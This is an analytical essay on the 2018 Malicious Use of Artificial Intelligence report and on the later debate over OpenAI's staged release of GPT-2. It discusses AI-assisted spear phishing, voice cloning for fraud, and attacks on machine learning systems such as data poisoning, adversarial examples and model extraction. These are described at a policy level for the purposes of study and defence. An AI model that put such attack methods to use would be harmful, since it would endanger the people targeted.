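# The 2018 Malicious Use of AI Report and Its Call for Researchers to Weigh Dual Use

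## How the report came about and why it called AI dual use

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* is a report of about 100 pages that Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and 24 co-authors from 14 institutions published in February 2018. They wanted to know how criminals, terrorists and repressive governments might use artificial intelligence (AI) to do harm, and how others could forecast and prevent such uses and limit the damage where prevention failed. They defined malicious use as any practice that aims to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. Much of the report concerns attacks and defences, but one of its four recommendations is that AI researchers take the possible misuse of their own work seriously. The authors also asked whether researchers should keep publishing everything by default.

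### Openness in machine learning in early 2018

Most of the progress in AI during the 2010s came from machine learning, in which software learns a task from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Researchers put their papers online, and many added the source code, so anyone could download a new method, run it and adapt it. Other groups often reproduced a new algorithm within days or weeks. The authors observed that when laboratories withheld results, they usually did so to protect intellectual property, for instance to keep a rival from publishing the next step first.

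It is harder to say how open the field really was. Zhou, Brunke and colleagues (2023), in *What is the Impact of Releasing Code with Publications?*, searched for code belonging to papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and found it for 27.6% of the papers from 2016. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), from the conference's own reproducibility programme, put the share below half for 2018 and at 74.4% for 2019, when the organisers had begun to expect code. Other areas of AI shared much less. Gundersen and Kjensmo (2018), in *State of the Art*, examined 400 papers from two broader AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI, and found none that documented everything another team would need to repeat the work. Only 6% of the 400 algorithms came with code, according to Futurism's *The specter of replication*. In the same month as the report, Science's *Artificial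 intelligence faces reproducibility crisis* (2018) included the complaint that unpublished code had kept researchers from reproducing many key results.

So the report somewhat overstated how open the field was at the time. This weakens its argument less than it might seem to, because attackers have no use for the average paper and the most influential results were open. Zhou and colleagues found that the most-cited 1% of NeurIPS papers came with code throughout 2016–2020. But citations measure a paper's usefulness to other researchers, which may differ from its usefulness to criminals.

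### The workshop and the authors

The report grew out of a workshop called "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence", held in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017. Brundage, from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Avin, from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, chaired it. Both institutes studied threats to humanity as a whole. The organisers invited experts in cybersecurity, AI governance, AI safety, counter-terrorism and law enforcement, according to a notice from the Cambridge centre. The group met under Chatham House rules, which allow participants to use what they hear but not to reveal who said it.

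The first day opened with talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics that focused on risks the speakers thought were underexplored. In the afternoon, small groups worked through possible attacks and then possible defences. Fewer people stayed for the second day. They agreed that the field needed a research agenda and voted on which countermeasures looked both useful and tractable, which set the priorities for the writing. In Y Combinator's podcast episode *A.I. Policy and Public Perception* (2018), Brundage described the method as getting people from different disciplines to give their best guesses of what was possible and then rank the risks. This is a reasonable way to start on a subject with little data, but it yields only expert judgement.

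Brundage, Avin and others then wrote a draft from the workshop notes and their own research, and sent it to all the attendees and to other specialists. Avin presented the findings in a talk shortly before publication. The project took "almost a year of sustained work", according to OpenAI's *Preparing for malicious uses of AI* (2018). The authors were already writing about fake video, and how AI would let people with little expertise produce it, when deepfakes appeared online. These were videos, most of them pornographic, in which machine learning software had put one person's face on another's body. The authors added a passage on them.

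The report's appendix lists 36 workshop participants, only 16 of whom became authors. The other 20 include the Cambridge security researcher Ross Anderson, Jan Leike and Victoria Krakovna of the AI laboratory DeepMind, and Tim Hwang, then at Google. Ten of the report's 26 authors, among them Owain Evans and Jacob Steinhardt, are not on the list. Some press accounts confused the two groups. Vice, for example, reported that 26 researchers had met in Oxford and that the report was the result. Attendance at the workshop doesn't show how much agreement there was behind the report, because attending committed nobody to its conclusions, and even the authors wrote that many disagreements remained among them.

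Besides the two chairs' institutes, the main institutions were OpenAI, then a non-profit AI laboratory; the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which campaigns for digital rights; and the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei came from OpenAI and Peter Eckersley from the EFF. Helen Toner was at the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of research, at the time of the workshop, and Allan Dafoe was at Yale. The organisations did not all share the same concern. EFF's note on the release focused on the insecurity of ordinary computers, which it considered a poor platform for machine learning systems that make important decisions.

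### What the authors left out

The report covered only technology that already existed, at least as a research demonstration, or that seemed plausible within five years. Cussins (2018), in *How to Prepare for the Malicious Use of AI*, took this limit as a sign of urgency. The University of Cambridge's launch announcement, *Global AI experts sound the alarm*, referred more loosely to the next decade.

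They also considered only deliberate harm. This excluded accidents and biased algorithms whose makers intend no injury. It also excluded mass unemployment, which might endanger security indirectly, and races in which developers cut corners on safety for fear of each other. The authors did not think these dangers were small. But unlike an accident, a deliberate attacker looks for weak points and changes tactics once somebody fixes them, and this difference shaped the rest of the report. Computer security had decades of experience with such opponents, so the authors kept returning to it for models.

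### What "dual use" meant

In its narrower sense, dual use describes technology with both civilian and military applications. The report used the term in that sense and in a wider one, which covers any technology that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. It applied the term to AI systems and to the knowledge of how to design them, so a published paper could be dual use even if nobody had yet built anything with it.

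The Malicious Use of AI report called AI dual use "in the same sense that human intelligence is", because some tasks that require intelligence are benign and others are not. Many tasks that people would like to automate have both kinds of use. A program that finds security flaws in software can help the owner repair them or an intruder exploit them, and a drone that can deliver a parcel by itself needs few new abilities to deliver a bomb. The report added that research into the basic workings of AI seemed dual use by its nature.

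If the harmful application needs the same abilities as the useful one, researchers may be unable to avoid producing work that somebody could misuse. Banning dual-use research would then amount to banning AI research. The authors accepted this, adding only that some lines of work might call for special caution.

A label that fits nearly everything arguably gives researchers little guidance. Human intelligence is also dual use, but nobody treats that as a reason for prepublication review. Brundage came close to this objection when he told Y Combinator that AI was "dual-use, or even omni-use". Researchers need to know which results add more to an attacker's powers than to everyone else's, and the definition doesn't help them identify those results. The authors knew the matter was unsettled, and in an appendix of open questions they asked whether the term should apply to the field as a whole,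 or to single algorithms, hardware, software or data.

Nuclear technology, chemistry and biology are the familiar dual-use fields, and each has materials or equipment that an inspector can count. The authors thought AI had more in common with cryptography. Both consist of algorithms, run on general-purpose computers, have a very wide range of legitimate uses, and can protect people as well as harm them. Governments had tried to restrict cryptography through export controls, with poor results, and the authors warned against restricting AI in the same way without great care.

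### From six properties to three changes in threats

Dual use by itself shows only that misuse is possible. To argue that misuse would get worse, the authors had to explain what AI changes for attackers. They listed six properties of AI that bear on security, starting with dual use.

The second is that AI systems are commonly both efficient and scalable. The report calls a system efficient if, once trained, it can do a task faster or more cheaply than a person, and scalable if more computing power or more copies of the system let it do the task many more times. Facial recognition is both, since one program can watch many camera feeds for far less than paying people to watch them. The definition of efficiency excludes training, and humans were still much better at learning because they needed fewer examples. But somebody who gets hold of a finished system doesn't have to train it.

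Third, AI can exceed human ability, as it had in chess and Go, and the authors saw no reason in principle why it could not do so in other tasks. Fourth, it can increase anonymity and psychological distance. An assassin who sends an autonomous weapon doesn't have to be present or look at the victim. Fifth, AI advances can spread rapidly. Powerful computers and drones cost money, but software and scientific findings travel easily, and the authors expected that slowing their spread would be difficult. Finally, the AI systems of the day had weaknesses that nobody knew how to remove. An attacker could corrupt the data a system learned from, or feed it an adversarial example, meaning an input with small alterations, sometimes invisible to people, that make the system misclassify it.

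The authors predicted from these properties that, unless adequate defences appeared, progress in AI would expand existing threats, introduce new ones, and change the typical character of attacks. Spear phishing illustrates the reasoning.

Phishing is an attempt to get information or money out of people by posing as someone they trust. Most phishers send the same text to a huge number of addresses and rely on the few recipients who fall for it. In spear phishing, the attacker writes to one chosen victim, often posing as a friend or colleague. Such messages succeed more often, but each new victim requires skilled work. The attacker has to pick someone worth the effort, study that person's social and professional circle, and write something believable.

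Suppose that software takes over part of the research and the writing. An attack is profitable when the likely takings exceed the cost. To use invented figures, if a tailored message costs $200 in labour and one in ten succeeds, only victims who would yield more than $2,000 are worth approaching. If the cost falls to $2, the threshold falls to $20, and people whom skilled criminals would have ignored become worthwhile targets. Attackers who already had the skills can send far more messages, and because the software spreads easily, others who never had the skills can join in. They might not need to speak the victim's language. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes this growth in the number of attackers, the attacks each can carry out, and the range of victims as the expansion of an existing threat.

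The report also argued that anonymity and distance would make people more willing to attack, but the support for this is thin. It noted that military drone operators, who work far from the battlefield but still watch their targets, frequently develop post-traumatic stress, which is evidence that distance has not spared them. The idea that greater distance would embolden a fraudster is a guess.

The report predicted new threats because AI can exceed human abilities and because AI systems have unsolved weaknesses. Few people can imitate another person's voice well, but speech synthesis was becoming able to, and a fraudster could use it to follow a forged email with a phone call in the voice of the victim's employer. Attackers can also exploit the weaknesses in an AI system to harm the people who rely on it.

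Phishing shows how AI could change the character of attacks. Attackers have had to choose between a few effective attacks and many weak ones. Automation weakens that trade-off, so tailored messages should make up a growing share of phishing. More generally, the report predicted that the typical attack would become more effective, more targeted, harder to trace, and more likely to exploit flaws in AI. It examined these changes in digital security (attacks on computer systems), physical security (attacks on people and infrastructure, for instance with drones) and political security (surveillance, propaganda and faked video).

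Little of this had happened yet. Researchers at the security company ZeroFox had built a fully automated system that wrote tailored messages on Twitter, and a high proportion of recipients clicked on the links. Russian hackers had sent tailored messages carrying malicious software to more than 10,000 Twitter users in the US Defense Department, though apparently with considerable human labour. The authors knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI. In a survey at Black Hat, a conference for security professionals, 62% of respondents expected one within twelve months, but this is better evidence of the profession's mood than of what attackers would do. The case for alarm was a forecast based on falling costs, and costs fall for defenders too. A spam filter, for example, becomes cheaper per message as it grows. The authors did not claim to know which side would gain more in the long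 run.

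## What the report asked researchers to do

"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" made four recommendations. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers to prevent malicious uses, and should avoid measures that hold back research unless the benefits justify it. Researchers and engineers should take the dual-use nature of their work seriously. The field should look for good practices in areas with more experience of dual use, such as computer security, and adopt those that fit AI. The discussion should include more people, including national security experts, ethicists, businesses that build AI into their products, and the general public.

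*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* asks researchers to take dual use seriously by letting the possibility of misuse influence what they work on and what their community expects of its members. It also asks them to contact "relevant actors" when they can foresee a harmful application. It suggests, for example, that they consider how others might apply a project before choosing it, and that they offer expertise to policymakers. Following this advice, a researcher whose software could fool the voice check on a telephone banking line might warn the banks before publishing. The report does not say how likely or serious a harm must be before researchers should act, or what they should do if nobody heeds their warning.

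Participants at the Oxford workshop said that policymakers often lacked a deep understanding of the technology and might write bad rules. The report cited the European Union's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, as one that is hard to apply to machine learning. Researchers, meanwhile, were reluctant to discuss malicious use because they feared it would damage the field's reputation, reduce its funding or bring regulation too early. Each problem makes the other worse, because policymakers learn less when researchers stay silent, and a badly written rule then confirms the researchers' fears. This is plausible, but it rests on what people said at a workshop. The report did not measure how many researchers kept quiet for these reasons.

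They also wanted universities and employers to make researchers more attentive to misuse. They suggested teaching ethics and security to future developers, but knew of no long-term research on whether such courses affect AI researchers' later decisions. Companies and research groups could sign ethical standards, such as the 2017 Asilomar AI Principles, but the authors worried about "greenwash", meaning statements that improve an organisation's image without changing its conduct. They only asked how well whistleblower protections had worked in other fields and whether such protections could help prevent the misuse of AI.

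### Practices from computer security

Workshop participants thought red teaming was clearly worth adopting. In red teaming, an organisation asks a group of experts, the red team, to attack its systems and working practices, within limits that prevent lasting damage. A blue team may try to stop them. The organisation then fixes the weaknesses the red team found. The report urged AI developers to make this a priority, especially in critical systems. Many of the attacks it described were still hypothetical, and exercises could show how much skill they required and how well they worked. But the authors did not know whether a red team could find most of the serious flaws in an AI system or whether there were too many ways to attack one. They also asked how teams could share their lessons without teaching attackers. Participants were much more sceptical of formal verification, mathematically proving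 that a system behaves as intended, because modern AI systems are so complex.

Coordinated disclosure deals with flaws that somebody has already found. Security specialists call a flaw that isn't publicly known a zero-day, because defenders have had zero days to prepare. CERT/CC, an American centre that mediates between people who find flaws and the vendors whose products contain them, sets out the usual steps in *An Overview of the Coordination Process*. The finder reports the flaw privately to the vendor, which checks it, prepares a fix (a patch) and says when it will be ready. The finder may test the patch. Both sides draft public notices, show them to each other and publish on the same day. When CERT/CC handles a case itself, it typically plans to publish 45 days after first trying to reach the vendor, so a vendor can't prevent publication by ignoring the report.

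Several of these steps have no obvious counterpart in AI. A vendor can often patch ordinary software by rewriting the faulty lines. A trained model's behaviour comes from a huge number of numerical values that nobody wrote by hand, so there may be no faulty line to rewrite. Developers can retrain the model on examples of the attack, but this takes computing power, may make the model less accurate on ordinary inputs, and may not stop a slightly different attack. The report asked what the equivalent of patching was and how to weigh these trade-offs.

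The report also asked whom researchers should notify of a vulnerability, since the people who develop an algorithm may not be the ones who use it in products. Even with ordinary software, CERT/CC advises extra care when supply chains are complex, and those involved have to decide how far down the chain to send the warning. The report's appendix asked whether everyone should presume AI systems vulnerable until proven secure. If so, a private warning about another adversarial example would achieve little.

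Disclosure depends on goodwill, so some vendors pay a bounty to anyone who finds a flaw and reports it responsibly. The authors did not know whether vendors would extend their bounties to flaws specific to AI. Much machine learning software is free and comes from universities or open-source projects, which may have no money for bounties. The authors wondered whether governments or charities could pay instead.

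Security specialists try to forecast attacks using records such as how often people discover and exploit zero-days. The report proposed similar forecasts of how progress in AI would help attackers, along with closer tracking of that progress. The records for AI were poorer, because nobody had comprehensively tracked its performance across different tasks. The report also asked whether anyone could say in advance, with high confidence, which capabilities were likely to be abused. Much of its advice depends on the answer, because researchers can only warn people about misuses they foresee.

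### The warning from cryptography

The report advised against copying some of the ways governments had handled dual-use technology. Its main example was the control of cryptography through export rules such as the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which a group of countries restricts exports of arms and dual-use goods. The report said governments might, by default, extend similar controls to AI.

American encryption export rules of the 1990s had lasting side effects. According to *FREAK Attack* (2015), from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, companies could export most products only if their encryption keys were short enough for a computer to find by trying every possibility. The protocol that secured web connections therefore included a weak "export mode". Online commerce came to need strong encryption, and the government could not control software distributed over the internet.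 The Clinton administration lifted most of the controls in 1999, according to the law firm McGuireWoods' *Encryption and the Consequences of Public Policy*. But export mode stayed in the protocol because some software still relied on it. In 2015 researchers showed that an attacker positioned between a user and a website could trick both into using it, then break the key in about seven hours for about $100. About 12% of popular websites were vulnerable, as was the National Security Agency's site.

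Only part of this applies to AI. The controls became unworkable partly because software crosses borders easily, and AI models do too. But the damage in 2015 came from a weakness that the rules had put into everybody's products. A laboratory that declines to publish a model doesn't weaken anyone else's product, so the episode is a better argument against government export controls than against restraint by researchers.

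### The argument for publishing less

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* argued that sharing all AI research by default gives attackers more powerful tools. Researchers customarily put papers, and often code, online for anyone to use. Because AI is dual use and spreads rapidly, a new method may help a criminal as much as an honest developer. The report therefore asked whether it might be right to delay or withhold some findings for security reasons, as computer security researchers already did when they kept a flaw quiet until the vendor could fix it.

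Withholding a result is justified only if publishing it would add more harm than good and withholding it would keep it from at least some attackers for long enough to matter. Whether these conditions hold depends on the result, and the report did not try to show that either holds in general.

The report acknowledged that openness lets researchers build on each other's work, encourages collaboration and brings theoretical advances into many applications. It also doubted that limits on the spread of code could fully succeed by themselves, because some people would not comply and well-resourced attackers could steal it. But it said that a combination of better-secured systems, careful disclosure and greater awareness among policymakers could probably hinder less capable actors. This would still help, because the report expected much of the growth in attacks to come from people who had previously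 lacked the skill.

The authors also foresaw that companies might cite the risk of misuse to justify secrecy when their real motive was to stay ahead of competitors. They asked anyone who adopted restrictive practices from other fields to explain their reasons publicly so that others could evaluate them. Their model was the debate in biology over gain-of-function research, in which scientists make organisms more dangerous to understand certain threats better. This safeguard is limited, because outsiders need to know a good deal about a withheld result to judge whether the secrecy is justified, and telling them reveals part of what the laboratory wanted to withhold.

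### Three ways to limit access

Pre-publication risk assessment means analysing what harm a capability could do if it became widely available, then deciding whether to publish it and in how much detail. Computer security researchers often publish a proof of concept, which shows that a flaw is real, but withhold the fully working attack. The report suggested starting with areas of special concern, such as work on attacking machine learning systems, but questioned whether even this was premature while few critical systems used AI. It acknowledged that withholding details slows research and obstructs legitimate applications. If withholding became common, the field would need new institutions. The report gave the example of a body that would hold back a paper until safeguards existed, while ensuring the researchers still got credit for being first.

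Under central access, customers send requests to a provider's data centres and receive the results, but never the underlying code. Companies already sold image recognition this way. The provider can prohibit malicious use in its terms, which gives it legal recourse, and can limit how fast anyone uses the service, which makes mass attacks harder. The report admitted that central access is vulnerable to model extraction, in which an attacker sends the system many inputs and uses the recorded outputs to reconstruct it. Well-intentioned researchers also lose the chance to study how the system works. Central access concentrates power in the organisations that run the services, and they or their employees could misuse it. Some workshop participants considered this concentration of power the biggest threat from AI, although the report left such systemic dangers outside its scope.

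Selective sharing gives a sensitive result only to people or organisations that meet certain criteria, such as good security or a willingness to accept random inspections. The authors compared it to the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, through which companies tell each other about cyberattacks. Trusted organisations might, for instance, receive a program that automatically finds security flaws, and use it to identify what needs repair. The developers would publish the program if wider release was judged harmless. The authors expected selective sharing to bring only a fraction of the benefit of open-source publication, because fewer people would examine the work. They also left open how to judge who was trustworthy.

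### An example: software that imitates a voice

The report gave software that can speak in a chosen person's voice as an example of something that might be too risky to publish in full. The company Lyrebird was reportedly about to offer this as a service. Criminals could use it for phishing and disinformation, but security testers could also use it, for instance to check whether a company's staff would fall for a faked call.

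A few months later, *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) described a Google system that could imitate a person's voice from a few seconds of their speech. One neural network converts the recording into a list of numbers that characterises the voice. Another uses those numbers and a written text to produce a spectrogram, which shows how strong each frequency is at each moment, and a third turns the spectrogram into sound. The researchers mentioned the risk of impersonation and the hope of restoring natural speech to people who have lost their voice.

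A diagram in the report's appendix ranks what a laboratory might publish by how open it is. The more the laboratory shares, the less skill others need to reproduce the capability. The least open option is a vague description of the achievement. If Google had announced only that it could imitate a voice from a few seconds of speech, other large speech laboratories could probably have worked out a method, helped by knowing that one existed, but hardly any criminals could have. Honest users would have gained almost nothing, because people without a voice would have had no software, and researchers could not have checked the claim or studied the method to detect fakes.

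Publishing pseudocode, an outline of a program's steps written for human readers, reveals more. A competent machine learning engineer with enough data and computing power can build the system from it. Google's detailed paper, which came without code, revealed about as much. *Real-time Voice Cloning* (Jemine, 2019), a master's thesis at the University of Liège, described rebuilding the system from the paper, public recordings and other people's open-source code. This still took considerable work, and Jemine had no access to Google's private recordings of 18,000 speakers. In Google's tests, listeners rated the likeness of the imitations at 3.03 out of 5 when the network that characterises voices had learned from the private recordings, and 2.54 when it had learned from public ones. When Jemine submitted the thesis, the last part of the system was unfinished, though an earlier prototype had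 cloned most voices with some background noise. Publication at this level excludes unskilled attackers, but also patients and small clinics without an engineer.

The most open releases include source code, trained models and tutorials. With these, anyone who can install a program and get a short recording of a victim can imitate the victim's voice, while honest users keep the full benefit of the release. If a laboratory releases the code without the trained model, users have to train the model themselves. Some groups also leave out settings that the code needs to work well.

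Jemine, a student, built a graphical interface so that people could clone voices on consumer hardware with little time or effort. About a year after Google's paper, this work was moving the technique from the middle of the scale of openness to the open end. Google's decision not to release its code, whatever the reasons, did not hold unskilled users back for long. A laboratory that publishes a full description but no code is relying on everyone who can rebuild the system to show the same restraint.

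Anyone assessing voice imitation research before publication would have to consider what a release adds to what criminals can already get. The Next Web (2017) had reported that Lyrebird's software needed only a minute of audio, so the capability was publicly known by 2018. An assessor might have approved the paper and some audio samples but held back the trained model until there was a reliable way to detect its output. Jia and colleagues checked that their generated voices were easy to distinguish from real ones, but this offers little protection to someone who answers an unexpected phone call.

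Lyrebird planned to offer a cloud service, which is close to central access. The provider could block a customer who requested thousands of messages, but a fraudster impersonating one company director may need only one. The provider could also make customers read out a sentence chosen on the spot to prove that the voice was their own. That would exclude people who have lost their voice and have only old recordings, though they perhaps have the best claim to the service. An attacker might also use the service's output to train a copy of the model.

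Lyrebird drew the opposite conclusion from the danger. Scientific American reported that the company's ethics statement warned of manipulated court evidence and stolen identities, but the company argued that making the technology available to everyone would reduce the risk, because people would learn that recordings can be faked. Its co-founder Jose Sotelo told the Californian broadcaster KQED that this was "basically the only solution available". The argument is a good reason to demonstrate the technology, which a few samples could do. It is a much weaker reason to give everyone the tool, which Lyrebird had a commercial interest in doing.

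With selective sharing, Google could have given the model to hospitals, security testers and researchers working on detection, on condition that they kept it secure. Patients could then have used it through a hospital. But each additional recipient would have made a leak more likely, and someone would have had to decide which hospitals qualified.

### What the authors recommended and what they left for study

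The authors recommended that researchers consider misuse, warn those affected and learn from computer security, and they were definite that developers should use red teaming. They listed the three ways to limit access, along with procedures for disclosing AI flaws, as subjects for further research, but did not recommend adopting any of the three. They posed most of the details as questions. They said they wanted to encourage discussion of when the arguments against open sharing might outweigh those for it.

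The report isn't entirely consistent about openness. None of its four recommendations mentions it, yet a later chapter includes "experimenting with novel openness models", where appropriate, among the recommendations that people "can and should" act on immediately. A laboratory could reasonably have taken this as advice to start withholding some results, although the report gave no test for choosing which ones.

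## How researchers responded, from 2018 to early 2020

### The launch and the headlines

Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the report, announced it on OpenAI's website on 20 February 2018. They put the recommendation on dual use first, and named pre-publication risk assessment and selective sharing as potential solutions. They added that OpenAI had spent two years working on its internal policies and now wanted to discuss these issues with a wider audience. EFF's short post on insecure computers did not mention that the report questioned open publication.

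Several journalists treated secrecy as the main news. MIT Technology Review ran a headline about experts calling "for more secrecy on AI", and Slashdot linked to the article under the title *AI Experts Say Some Advances Should Be Kept Secret*. In the article itself, part of which the Genetic Literacy Project reprinted, MIT Technology Review said only that some research "may need to be kept secret". In *Making AI More Secret Could Prevent Us From Making It Better*, Futurism said the researchers recommended withholding or delaying publication, but they had only asked whether this might be appropriate. Futurism objected that secrecy would not stop criminals, that companies already hid much of their work, and that outsiders need to examine algorithms for bias. These are fair objections to a general policy of secrecy, but the report had not proposed one.

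AI researchers who had not worked on the report published few direct responses to it. Most of the reaction came from journalists and from organisations already concerned with AI risk. Simonite (2018) wrote in Wired, in *Why Artificial Intelligence Researchers Should Be More Paranoid*, that the field needed to pay more attention to the moral burdens of its work. Cussins, writing for the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the report as a step forward. A columnist in the Taipei Times (2018) thought it filled "a serious gap in our thinking". None of the other researchers had yet lost access to anything because of the report, and it is hard to tell whether they agreed with it or weren't interested.

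### The missing estimates of risk

In *What's missing from the Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence report?* (2018), the British analyst Jon Collins criticized the report for repeatedly calling threats "plausible" and going little further. Security professionals define risk as probability multiplied by impact. To use invented figures, a 1% chance of losing $100 million and a 50% chance of losing $2 million both give an expected loss of $1 million, while a 1% chance of losing $2 million gives only $20,000. All three events are plausible, so the word doesn't help anyone decide which to deal with first.

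"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" could be defended as an exploration of possible risks and a proposal for a research agenda. Precise figures for attacks that nobody had yet observed would have been largely invented. But the report also made predictions. In a passage excerpted by Digital Scholarship, it focused on attacks "we are likely to see soon if adequate defenses are not developed". According to Vice, it also predicted that attackers' ability to do harm would grow significantly if open access to the latest research continued for five years. These are claims about probability, even without numbers. Someone deciding whether to withhold a result also needs at least a rough estimate of the harm to weigh against the lost benefits. Collins's objection therefore matters little if the report is read as a survey, but it does matter if the report is used to decide what to publish.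 A year later, OpenAI had to make such a decision without those estimates.

### Why OpenAI withheld GPT-2

By early 2019 Brundage had joined Clark and Amodei at OpenAI. In its 2018 charter, the company predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. One of the report's authors at OpenAI said of publication norms that "talk is cheap", according to Shevlane's Oxford thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with people in AI research.

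The first test was GPT-2, a language model, which is a program that learns to predict the next word of a text and writes by repeatedly adding a likely one. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numerical values that training adjusts, compared with 117 million in its predecessor. When OpenAI gave it two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it continued with a news story that quoted an invented Dr Jorge Pérez of the University of La Paz. Getting text this coherent often took several attempts.

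Staff at OpenAI began to ask whether they had built deepfakes for text. A senior employee told Shevlane about generating false stories about Brexit on a laptop in an airport. The employee also said that people had urged the company not to release the model before the American elections of November 2018. Staff also wanted to set a precedent, because they thought later models would be more dangerous and the field would need practice. In January 2019 they noticed that Google researchers had listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a similar system, and they wanted to shape the discussion before others did. Critics who suspected OpenAI of trying to send a message were therefore partly right, although wanting to change publication norms is different from wanting publicity.

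On 14 February 2019 OpenAI published a technical paper, the smallest version of GPT-2 and code for generating text with it. It withheld the larger versions, the training code and the dataset, and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". It promised to discuss the strategy again within six months but gave no date for releasing the rest. It first described the policy as staged release in May. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), OpenAI's own account, explains that the intervals between releases were meant to leave time for analysing risks and benefits as the models grew.

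| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| February | 124 million | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from the larger models and a basic detection method |
| August | 774 million | Account of the release strategy and a standard agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A model for detecting GPT-2's text |

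OpenAI had originally given the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million.

### The dispute among researchers

This time researchers responded in large numbers. According to Axios' *Keeping AI away from the bad guys*, no major laboratory was known to have kept AI work secret for safety reasons before. Howard's (2019) *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* described the reaction of academic language researchers as "largely (but not exclusively) negative".

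Anima Anandkumar, a professor at Caltech and a research director at the chip company Nvidia, called OpenAI's decision to withhold the model "Malicious BS". According to Vincent (2019) in The Verge, she argued that OpenAI had kept it from the wrong people, because most academics could not afford to train such a model but a government running a propaganda campaign could. An assistant professor at New York University thought that one person with enough computing power could reproduce the results in a month or two. Shevlane puts the computing cost at roughly $25,000 to $50,000.

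Brundage replied that OpenAI was "acutely aware" of the loss to researchers and was considering letting more people test the model. He also pointed out that releasing it would be irreversible. A laboratory that withholds a model can still publish it later, but can't recall it once people have downloaded it. Anandkumar's argument is convincing about governments, but less so about small-time spammers, who could have run a free model and would probably not have paid tens of thousands of dollars to train one.

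Delip Rao, who had worked on detecting fake news, doubted that the model was dangerous. He told Vincent that people who spread false stories mostly copy and paste from other stories, so the quality of the writing rarely holds them back. Spam filters also look at signals such as the sender's internet address. He thought OpenAI had not spent enough time "proving it was actually dangerous". Brundage answered that the company had consulted outside experts and had been warning about a broader class of systems as well as GPT-2, though it should have made the distinction clearer. According to VentureBeat, he and his colleague Amanda Askell said they were not highly confident that the model would do more good than harm. The two sides differed over whether a laboratory should need evidence of danger to withhold a model or confidence in its benefits to release it, and neither had the estimates that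 Collins had found missing.

The online magazine The Gradient published arguments for both positions. *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* recalled a mass of fake comments sent to the American communications regulator in favour of ending net neutrality. Their nearly identical wording had exposed them as fake. People can write varied comments, but GPT-2 could produce them faster and more cheaply. This is a good answer to Rao, because it shows how copying can expose a campaign. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* distinguished destructive technologies, such as chemical weapons, from deceptive ones, such as Photoshop. It argued that suppressing access makes sense only for some dangerous technologies, and that GPT-2 was not one of them.

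According to *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research* (Whittlestone and Ovadya, 2019), the machine learning researcher Zachary Lipton suggested that withholding GPT-2 was either futile or a disingenuous way to create hype. OpenAI had let journalists try the full model before publication, and some of them wrote headlines about a machine too powerful to release. Brundage said that OpenAI had told reporters the model sometimes failed and had hoped they would notice this themselves. Shevlane thinks any laboratory that withholds a model would attract suspicion, because it has to justify the decision by saying the model can do something new, and researchers hear this as a claim to scientific credit. GPT-2 was particularly open to the charge of hype because it used established methods on a larger scale.

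### EFF and the disclosure analogy

EFF, which had co-released the 2018 report, objected separately to OpenAI's use of the term "responsible disclosure". It argued that the comparison with software flaws failed because no vendor could fix society's vulnerability to convincing fake text, and because OpenAI had set no date for publication. EFF also denied that any delay would reduce the danger, because powerful institutions would reproduce the model in the meantime while the public learned less about it.

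EFF took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model. It asked for full access for academics and wider consultation before such decisions, and it complained that OpenAI had published a list of general risks instead of a rigorous assessment. It also feared that large companies would take the decision as permission to publish less. These views were compatible with EFF's part in the 2018 report. The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence had asked what the equivalent of a patch would be and whom researchers should notify, and no one had answered those questions when OpenAI began using the language of disclosure.

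The complaint about the missing date became much weaker in November, when OpenAI released the full model. The point about the vendor is stronger, though not quite complete. Email providers and social networks could have used a delay to improve their filters, much as vendors use one to write patches, but they can't protect someone who reads a fake article on an unfamiliar website.

### What happened during the nine months

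Staged release could work only if other laboratories cooperated. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, but nobody had yet publicly released a model as large as the full version. The software company Hugging Face chose not to release one.

In May, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI presented Grover, a similar model designed to write fake news, along with programs to detect its output. In their tests, people trusted its propaganda more than propaganda written by humans. The team held back the largest generator but sent it to researchers who asked by email. Rowan Zellers, the lead author, told Shevlane that he vetted applicants by searching their names on Google. He thought the biggest danger was "not releasing it", because then nobody would have defences when an adversary built something better.

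Other researchers published in full. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) report in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that two master's students at Brown University released a replica of GPT-2 to show that partial publication was pointless. One of them, Aaron Gokaslan, objected that delays in software disclosure often last only about a month. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI by saying that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published one, he said that the danger was a reason for openness, since researchers needed the tools to develop defences. Shevlane judges OpenAI's staged release a partial success that delayed the free availability of a comparable model by about four to seven months.

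OpenAI's partners used some of that time for research. In one group surveyed by Cornell researchers, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. A person had chosen some of the samples, as a propagandist might. When the team compared model sizes, people gave the 355-million-parameter model 6.07 out of 10 for credibility, the 774-million one 6.72 and the full model 6.91. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies found that they could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda for white supremacist, jihadist, Marxist and anarchist positions.

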